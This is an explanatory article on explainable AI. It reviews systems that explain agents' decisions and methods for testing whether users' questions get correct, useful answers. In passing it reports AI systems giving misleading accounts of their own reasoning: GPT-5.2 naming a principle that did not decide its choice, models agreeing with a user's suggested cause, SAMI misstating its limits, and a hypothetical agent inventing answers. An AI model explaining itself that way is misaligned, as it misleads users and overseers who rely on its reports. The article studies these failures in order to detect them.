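In the paper's example, a user asks how best to use the system's output. The search returns the descriptions of Ask-TMK itself, the ecology model, the "what if" experiment and the user. Their similarity scores are almost the same, at 63 to 65 per cent. The entry for "user" can't have helped much. The final answer sensibly recommends analysing simulation results and trying different parameters, but it is four sentences long when the instructions called for one or two.

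Sushri and colleagues tested Ask-TMK on 66 questions. All the answers scored high for accuracy and for including the relevant information, and 65 scored high for keeping to the question. But the developer of Ask-TMK scored the answers, and another researcher reviewed only some of the scores. The questions also didn't come from learners. The team adapted 57 from published question banks, and the other nine were specific to VERA.

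One of the nine questions was "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" It got top marks, although the material that Ask-TMK searched described VERA in general and contained no simulation results. An answer could therefore explain how simulations work, but not what had happened in this one. A current model would write a better answer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date, but it would still lack those results.

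The design model also takes work to build and maintain, though AI tools may reduce this work. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026) describes using AI to help produce TMK models from text, but for teaching skills rather than explaining an agent. Someone still has to check that the model matches the software after every update.

### SAMI: from the design to a single decision

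SAMI, another Georgia Tech agent, introduces students in large online classes to one another. It reads their introductory posts, picks out details such as hobbies and location, and suggests matches. In *Self-Explanation in Social AI Agents*, Basappa, Tekman and colleagues (2025) gave SAMI an explanation system that works much like Ask-TMK and tested it on the original version of the 66 questions.

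SAMI's developers judged 49 answers correct, eight partly correct and nine wrong. Six of the wrong answers were about SAMI's output, which the design model didn't specify. The higher scores for Ask-TMK don't show that the method improved, because the developers adapted the questions to a different system and graded more generously, counting "mostly correct" answers as "high" accuracy.

The students' questions looked quite different from those in the banks. In the first two weeks of a trial in two courses, 11 students asked 20 questions. One asked who else in the class enjoyed hiking, several asked about the contents of the design model, and one asked SAMI to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

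This version of SAMI could answer only questions about its general design, such as "What kind of data does SAMI learn from?", which have the same answer for everyone until the developers change the system. It could not answer "Why was I matched with student X?" because the answer depends on what two particular people wrote. Basappa and colleagues call the missing information "episodic knowledge", a record of how SAMI reached a particular decision and the details it took from students' posts.

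A later version tries to supply it. Preston de Miranda and colleagues describe this version in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). When a student posts a question, SAMI first decides whether it is about the general design or about a particular case. General questions go to the older system. For the rest, SAMI takes these steps:

1. It replaces any names with placeholders.
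2. GPT-4o mini decides whether the question is about the student's own details, the student's relationship to a match, other possible matches, or somebody else's private information.
3. SAMI looks up the relevant facts in its database, such as the interests two students share.
4. GPT-4o mini turns these facts into an answer.

In a test using a database built from their own team's posts, the researchers judged all 25 answers correct and complete. But looking up what two students have in common doesn't show which of those things SAMI used to match them. Suppose two students share hiking, chess and a time zone, and the matching algorithm used only the time zone. An answer that listed all three would be true of the students but would give two reasons that played no part in the match.

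The paper also gives the example of a "what if" question about whether a student would have got a different match if they had mentioned reading. A database lookup can't answer that, so SAMI would have to add reading to the student's details, run the matching again and compare the results. The published steps don't include this.

### Contrastive explanations from goals and plans

Contrastive questions are easier to answer when an agent's developers have written down its goals, options and preferences. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with "belief, desire, intention" (BDI) agents, which are of this type. The agent's plan is a tree that starts with a goal and branches wherever the agent has to choose.

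In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the staff kitchen, which needs a staff card, go to Ann's office if she is in, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
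- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Someone who asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card needs only two of these reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The method finds the point in the tree where the two options separate and drops the reasons that apply equally to both. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length as full answers grew beyond ten parts.

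Winikoff used responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Some people got full explanations, some got shorter, contrastive ones and some got none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But when people compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two.

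Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. That's a good reason not to show everyone a full explanation automatically.

Winikoff suggests that the explanation in one pancake scenario may have used the wrong alternative. It compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. This would not have helped someone wondering "why now?" An interface can avoid this problem by asking "What did you expect it to do instead?" before it answers.

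For agents that plan routes, a program can directly test the alternative a user asks about. In *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022), a user asks why a robot took one path instead of another. The program forces the robot onto the other path, plans all the robots' movements again and compares the total cost with that of the original plan. The explanation is either that the other path would have raised the total cost or that the cost was equal and the planner happened to find this one.

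That works if the planner always finds the best solution. If it doesn't, the alternative may be better, and the system should tell the user that the planner missed it. Even when it is correct, "the cost would be higher" gives a warehouse manager little to act on. Experts who reviewed the prototypes also wanted explanations to show chains of events, such as one robot's wait delaying a second robot and then a third.

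### AXIS: asking a simulator what would have happened

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses which changes to try and a simulator works out what would follow.

Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The language model gets a written description of the scene and sends the simulator short commands like these:

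| Command | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | What was vehicle 1 doing at time 40? | It was moving right, into vehicle 0's lane |
| what(2, 60) | What was vehicle 2 doing at time 60? | It was giving way |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | What if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane? | The drive would have been less safe and less efficient |
| remove(1) | What if vehicle 1 hadn't been there? | Vehicle 0 would have stayed in its lane |

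The language model revises its explanation after each result. It stops when it has enough information or after ten rounds, then writes a final answer. Here, vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had moved in front and was slowing it down. Without the simulator, the same language model generated a plausible but incorrect explanation, that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. In place of human judges, Claude 3.5 compared each explanation with one written by experts and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action.

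| Language model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted correctly | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | 56% | 53% |

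Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction rose for four. Next-action prediction improved for two and got worse for three. The percentages are consistent with a total of 22 questions, so a rise from 59 to 73 per cent would mean only three more correct predictions.

The way the researchers selected explanations probably makes AXIS look better than it is. AXIS produced a new explanation in every round, and for these results the researchers used the round with the best combined score for correctness and preference. The language model on its own didn't produce a series of explanations to choose from. A working product couldn't select its answers this way, because it wouldn't have an expert's explanation to compare them with.

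AXIS also did badly when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. A simulator can only test possibilities that a person or model proposes. The language models tended to treat every driver as sensible, so they never proposed the change that would have revealed the cause.

The driving scenarios were easy to rerun because they were already simulations. For the lunch agent, the developers would have to save all the search results and feed them back with one change, such as leaving out a bad review of the Thai restaurant. They should run each version several times because a language model may choose differently even when nothing has changed. If the agent picks the Thai restaurant in one run out of ten with the review and eight out of ten without it, the review probably mattered.

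### Why a fluent answer may be wrong

A language model could write convincing answers to all eight questions about the lunch, including the four for which the prototype has no data. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable to people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give several reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own output. They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its output, and writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Models tend to agree with people, so a user who asks "Was it because of the price?" may well be told that it was. They cite studies in which people found a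 model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

Self-explanations do contain some real information, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then tried to predict how the first model would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

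normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 0.3. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones.

This is evidence that models know something about their own decisions. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so this reasonable-sounding principle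 can't have been what decided its choice.

Nobody reading only the first answer could have spotted this. The test also used single decisions, with all the facts given in the question. An agent's action can depend on dozens of earlier steps, so there are more ways to name the wrong cause.

Supplying a design model doesn't fully solve the problem either. As Basappa and colleagues gradually removed information from SAMI's design model and instructions, the answers became less like the originals, but the language model kept answering after all of it was gone. Even with the full model, SAMI falsely claimed, in response to a test question about its limitations, that it served only students in five specialisations.

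A sensible approach is to have the language model word the answer using facts taken from records. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the model can say, using a fixed format and checking the result, because a model can still leave out or invent causes when it puts evidence from other sources into words. Chaduvula and colleagues would attach the evidence and the result of a reliability check to each explanation. They would also match each of the agent's stated intentions with what it did next, so that any difference is visible.

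Suppose the manager asks why the lunch agent didn't phone the first restaurant. A good answer would be "The booking form failed at 10:04 and 10:06, and I booked the second restaurant at 10:09. I have no record of whether I considered phoning." This is less satisfying than "They don't answer the phone before noon," which a language model could easily make up and the manager would probably believe.

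## Testing whether the questions and answers hold up in use

The lunch agent's answer about the phone call could be accurate but not useful. People outside the focus group might never ask why it didn't phone, or managers might read the answer and be no better at judging whether the next booking will go through. A team needs to test separately whether people ask these questions in ordinary use, whether the system answers them correctly, and whether the answers help.

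### Why people ask for explanations they won't use

Because of hypothetical bias, a participant who has never used the lunch agent may sincerely predict that she would check its reasons every time, but when she uses it, she may never open them because she is busy.

When people are offered specific explanations instead, they tend to accept any that seem to have no downside (the "why-not mentality"). One hidden downside, which Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, is that an explanation can lower trust by revealing flaws in a system that had seemed flawless.

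Asking about the past helps with both problems. For *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024), Droste and colleagues asked open questions about needs that had come up while people were using software. Deters and colleagues had 66 people name the three programs they had used most recently and describe up to five needs for each. The weakness of this approach is that people forget small puzzles.

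Counting which explanations people open is better still. Deters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made explanations available at every point in a program and recorded which ones people requested. Reading them took participants' own time, so they had a reason not to bother. But somebody has to write every explanation in advance. A team can test a few topics with less work by adding links such as "Why this restaurant?" and telling anyone who clicks that the answer isn't ready yet.

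### What people typed to a working system

In *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) built a chatbot to discuss a model that predicted a person's chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. People entered details such as age and sex, or played one of two ready-made passengers, and could ask anything, whether or not the chatbot could answer. In two weeks, the researchers collected 621 conversations of at least three messages, totalling 5,675 messages.

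The table shows how many conversations included each kind of question. The last column is a rough match to the XAI Question Bank.

| Question | Conversations | Question bank category |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my chance so low? | 73 | Why |
| What if I'm older? | 72 | What if |
| What do you know about me? | 57 | No match |
| Questions about the passenger data | 54 | Input |
| Which features matter most? | 31 | How |
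| What should I do to survive? | 24 | How to be that |
| Which class has the highest survival chance? | 22 | What if, loosely |
| Who is most likely to survive? | 20 | No match |
| Questions about the algorithm, code or accuracy | 14 | How, or Performance |
| Why do two passengers' predictions differ? | 1 | Why not, loosely |

The counts add up to 368, so at least 253 conversations (41 per cent) contained none of these questions. Some people changed the passenger's details and asked for another prediction, which let them answer a what-if question without asking it. Only one conversation included an explicit contrastive question ("why this and not that?"). People more often followed a prediction with something like "what about Jack?", a comparison that an analyst looking only for explicit contrastive questions would miss.

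All nine clinicians in the hospital study asked why-questions when interviewers invited them to, but fewer than one in eight of the chatbot conversations included one. Hypothetical bias may explain part of the difference. However, the clinicians were also thinking about patients at risk, while most of the chatbot's users came from the data science community and were exploring a well-known practice dataset. Neither study collected, for the same system, both the questions people asked when invited and the questions they asked in use, so neither can measure the bias.

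Typed questions aren't always spontaneous either. "What do you know about me?" was the only question in the table that the chatbot suggested with a button, and it came third. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) logged about 12 questions per person, but participants had to ask at least ten before they could continue.

People may ask too little unless the system suggests questions. In a pilot for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of a system that explains plans, lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers then added a feature that suggests questions. This probably helps users, but a team that does the same needs to mark suggested questions in the log so that it can tell them apart from those users thought of themselves.

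People raise questions in app reviews without being prompted. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) found a need for explanation in 77 of 1,730 reviews, about 4 per cent. Reviewers have little reason to expect an answer, so the low figure doesn't show that the other 96 per cent understood the app.

To compare elicited and logged questions, a team should sort both into the same categories and count how many people asked each kind. If nobody asks an elicited question in use, the reason may be hypothetical bias, but the interface may also already answer the question, or the event that would prompt it may not have happened yet. For example, users may not ask how the agent handles nut allergies until a colleague with a nut allergy joins them. The team should therefore keep questions with high harm scores even if they never appear in the log.

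### Why the questions change with experience

Unterbusch and colleagues distinguish between questions from people who are new to a system or feature and questions from people who already know it. A newcomer asks "How do you edit from this app???" An experienced user is more likely to ask why their credit score fell or why the screen won't rotate. After an update, experienced users can have beginners' questions again. In the study by Deters and colleagues, 11 responses mentioned needing an explanation when using a function for the first time or after it had changed.

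People also stop asking about things they have come to expect. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes the same detour around construction every day. Its owner may want a reason on Monday but not by Friday. The owner would probably ask again if the car took a different detour.

A fall in the number of questions can mean that people understand the agent or that they have given up asking. Their behaviour may help to show which is true. Deters and colleagues' participants reported 99 needs about how to use software, and for 82 of these they described behaviour that a program could detect, such as going back and forth between screens or cancelling an action. For privacy and security, this was true of only one need in 11. The participants were relying on memory, and nobody has yet tested how often people who behave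 this way have a question.

For the lunch agent, the equivalent signs might be that a user cancels a booking soon after the agent makes it, or repeats a request with one detail changed. The team should also record how long each person has used the agent, to compare questions from the first week of use with later ones.

### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated collection of questions that a system can answer correctly:

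coverage = questions answered correctly ÷ questions in the collection

The result depends heavily on the collection:

- Coverage of the elicited questions that developers worked from shows whether they built what they intended.
- Coverage of questions held back from the developers shows how the system copes with questions they didn't prepare for.
- Coverage of questions asked in use shows how well it serves the people using it now.

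The team should hold back a whole session rather than a random selection of questions. People in the same session pick up one another's subjects and wording, so a random selection would contain near-copies of questions the developers had seen. Kuźba and Biecek took a similar precaution by analysing conversations they had not used to train their chatbot.

Suppose the lunch agent's developers work from 50 elicited questions, and a colleague keeps another 20 from a session they haven't seen. After a month in use, the results look like this:

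| Collection | Questions | Correct answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited, seen by developers | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Elicited, held back | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Asked in use | 280 | 224 | 80% |
| Asked in use, without the three most common | 120 | 64 | 53% |

"Is lunch booked?", "Where is it?" and "What time?" account for 160 of the 280 questions asked in use, and the agent answers them correctly every time. It gets only about half of the rest right, so someone who just checks the time will find it more reliable than someone who asks an unusual question.

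Twenty held-back questions give only a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 66 per cent, but even the upper end is far below 94 per cent. AskJill's figures of 91 and 35 per cent likewise came from different collections, and Sushri and colleagues tested Ask-TMK only on prepared questions.

### Counting refusals and out-of-scope questions

People actually typed 300 questions to the lunch agent that month, including 20 that had nothing to do with it. The full results are:

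| Type of question | Correct | Declined | Wrong or invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the agent's work, data available | 224 | 4 | 12 | 240 |
| About the agent's work, data missing | 0 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Coverage should exclude the unrelated questions but include the 40 for which the agent had no data, because users wanted those answers and didn't get them. This gives 224 out of 280, or 80 per cent. If the team dropped those 40 as "out of scope", coverage would rise to 93 per cent. If the team kept all 300 questions and counted every justified refusal as a success, coverage would be 89 per cent.

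An honest refusal is still much better than an invented answer, so it deserves a separate score. The agent declined 24 (60 per cent) of the 40 questions it had no data for and invented answers to the other 16. The team should report the invented answers separately because users may act on them, along with the four needless refusals, which are probably the easiest to fix.

Two people should decide which questions are unrelated without seeing how the agent responded. This can be difficult because a question that sounds unrelated, such as "Will it rain on Friday?", may be related if the agent booked a table outside.

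### Finding out where an answer went wrong

In *SimXAI*, a language model selects one of 11 functions and puts the result into words. The model selected the right function for 86 per cent of 462 single questions. In separate tests of the wording, 92 to 94 per cent of its answers kept to what the function had returned. If both rates applied to the same questions and the errors were independent, about 80 per cent of questions would pass both steps. Even those answers could be wrong, because neither test checks whether the function's result is correct.

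The researchers also had 30 people use two versions of an older explanation chatbot, one with its original conversation software and the other with SimXAI in its place. Both versions had the same data and explanation tools, but people answered 59.0 per cent of the test questions correctly with the original and 92.1 per cent with SimXAI. The original had the information they needed, but they often couldn't get it. The researchers had chosen questions that the system could answer, so these figures don't measure coverage.

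### Whether explanations help people

Shymanski and colleagues taught two chess tactics to people they recruited online. The players then practised on up to ten puzzles, and a program recommended the best move when they chose a wrong one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third saw an actionable explanation instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then had up to five test puzzles without help.

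Scores were higher for solving a puzzle in fewer moves and less time:

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the empty group (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than the group with no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50) or the program (p = 0.85), or in their ratings of how well the program explained its moves (p = 0.21). The empty group had the highest average during practice, so a team that measured only practice might have chosen the empty explanation, which taught people least.

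The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. They kept about 56 per cent from each group, so uneven exclusions probably don't explain the result. But only 29 to 35 people per group completed the survey, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues go too far when they treat the lack of a significant difference as support for their view that people find both kinds of explanation equally satisfying.

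In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw game positions with explanations and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

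| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expected | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they relied on the description. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only 10 times out of 48. Showing an agent's latest step may therefore be a poor way to explain the agent. The manager can't tell from "Opening the booking form" whether the agent is looking for the cheapest restaurant or the nearest.

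The video may have done best because it let people watch the agent pursue its goal rather than read an explanation. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores.

### When people read too much into an explanation

Xuan and colleagues used a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some of their 316 participants saw how much each factor had contributed to an applicant's score. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one factor changed. Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanations contained the answers to only four, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

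Participants who had seen only the explanations and a brief note recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions about contributions and 16.4 per cent of those about curves. Interviews with nine other people suggest why. One interviewee saw that three factors had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that "we need to increase them". But a factor's contribution to the current score doesn't show what would happen if its value rose.

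Two other groups of participants had first practised with a chatbot, which they could not use during the test. One version of the chatbot pointed out when an explanation couldn't answer a question. The other version also gave a second explanation that could answer it.

| Preparation | Unanswerable questions recognised: contributions | Unanswerable questions recognised: curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
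| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, so they had learned more than to choose "cannot tell" more often. That habit alone could have raised their scores, since anyone who chose "cannot tell" every time would have got six of the ten questions right, more than the groups without a chatbot managed on average.

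### What satisfaction ratings miss

The full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised, but ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not change significantly. Someone who has misread a chart doesn't know it, so they will rate the chart as if they had understood it.

The loan-prediction study in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* shows how this can do harm. People who used the language-model assistant rated its explanations about as highly as other groups rated theirs, but were significantly worse at identifying the factors that mattered most to the model. When a person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, people with no explanations kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 11 per cent for those using the assistant.

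Ratings pick up faults that users can see. In the SimXAI study, 80 per cent of participants preferred the version that also helped them get more answers right, probably because they noticed when the other version misunderstood them. Ratings can therefore show whether people will tolerate an explanation, but a team needs to give them a task to find out whether they understood it.

For the lunch agent, one group could get no explanation, another could read "I chose the best match", and a third could read the real reasons. Everyone would then answer questions about a new booking:

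- Which restaurant would the agent choose if a vegan colleague joined?
- Which of these two bookings should you check before Friday?
- Would it phone if the form failed again? (The correct answer is "cannot tell", because the agent has no record of whether it considers phoning.)

Testing people before they see the explanation also helps. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), 60 people used explanations to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, before and after a conversation or 15 minutes of reading. Without the earlier test, the researchers could have mistaken what people already knew for an effect of the conversation.

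Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people per group to detect a medium-sized difference. A team with ten volunteers can still find out how people misread an explanation, but it can't show that one version works better than another.

### Updating the question set

The log should contain each question's exact wording and date, the agent's version, what was on screen, the user's role and experience, whether the system suggested the question, and how the system responded. Questions can reveal private information, so the team should remove names and set a date for deleting the log.

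Every week, someone should read all the questions that the agent declined or that users marked as badly answered. They should also check about 30 apparently successful answers, because neither the agent nor the user may have noticed a mistake. What happens next depends on the problem:

| Problem | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for a known question | "How come it's Luigi's?" | Add the wording to the question set |
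| Data available but no answer | "Which calendars did you open?" | Build the answer |
| Data missing | "Was Thursday free when you looked?" | Decide whether to record it, and meanwhile say that the agent doesn't know |
| Unclear question | "What's with the folder?" | Ask the person, or take it to a new session |
| Objection | "Stop reading my calendar." | Pass it to whoever decides what the agent may do |

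A question that points to possible serious harm should go straight to the person responsible for safety. Otherwise, the team should hold new sessions when:

- the agent is about to get a new ability or permission, since there is no log of questions about it yet
- a new kind of user is about to start using it
- more than 10 per cent of relevant questions fit no existing category for two months in a row
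- people often cancel or redo the agent's work without asking anything
- a year has passed since the last session

The 10 per cent threshold and the yearly session are judgement calls, and a team whose agent handles money or medicines should be stricter. The yearly session matters because some concerns, especially about privacy, may not appear in the log.

The team should run separate sessions for newcomers and for people who have used the agent for months. Both groups can look at real cases from the log, with permission and without names, and write down their own questions before they see what other users asked. Once developers have used the held-back questions to fix the system, those questions can no longer test it, so the team should hold back one of the new sessions from the developers for the next round.
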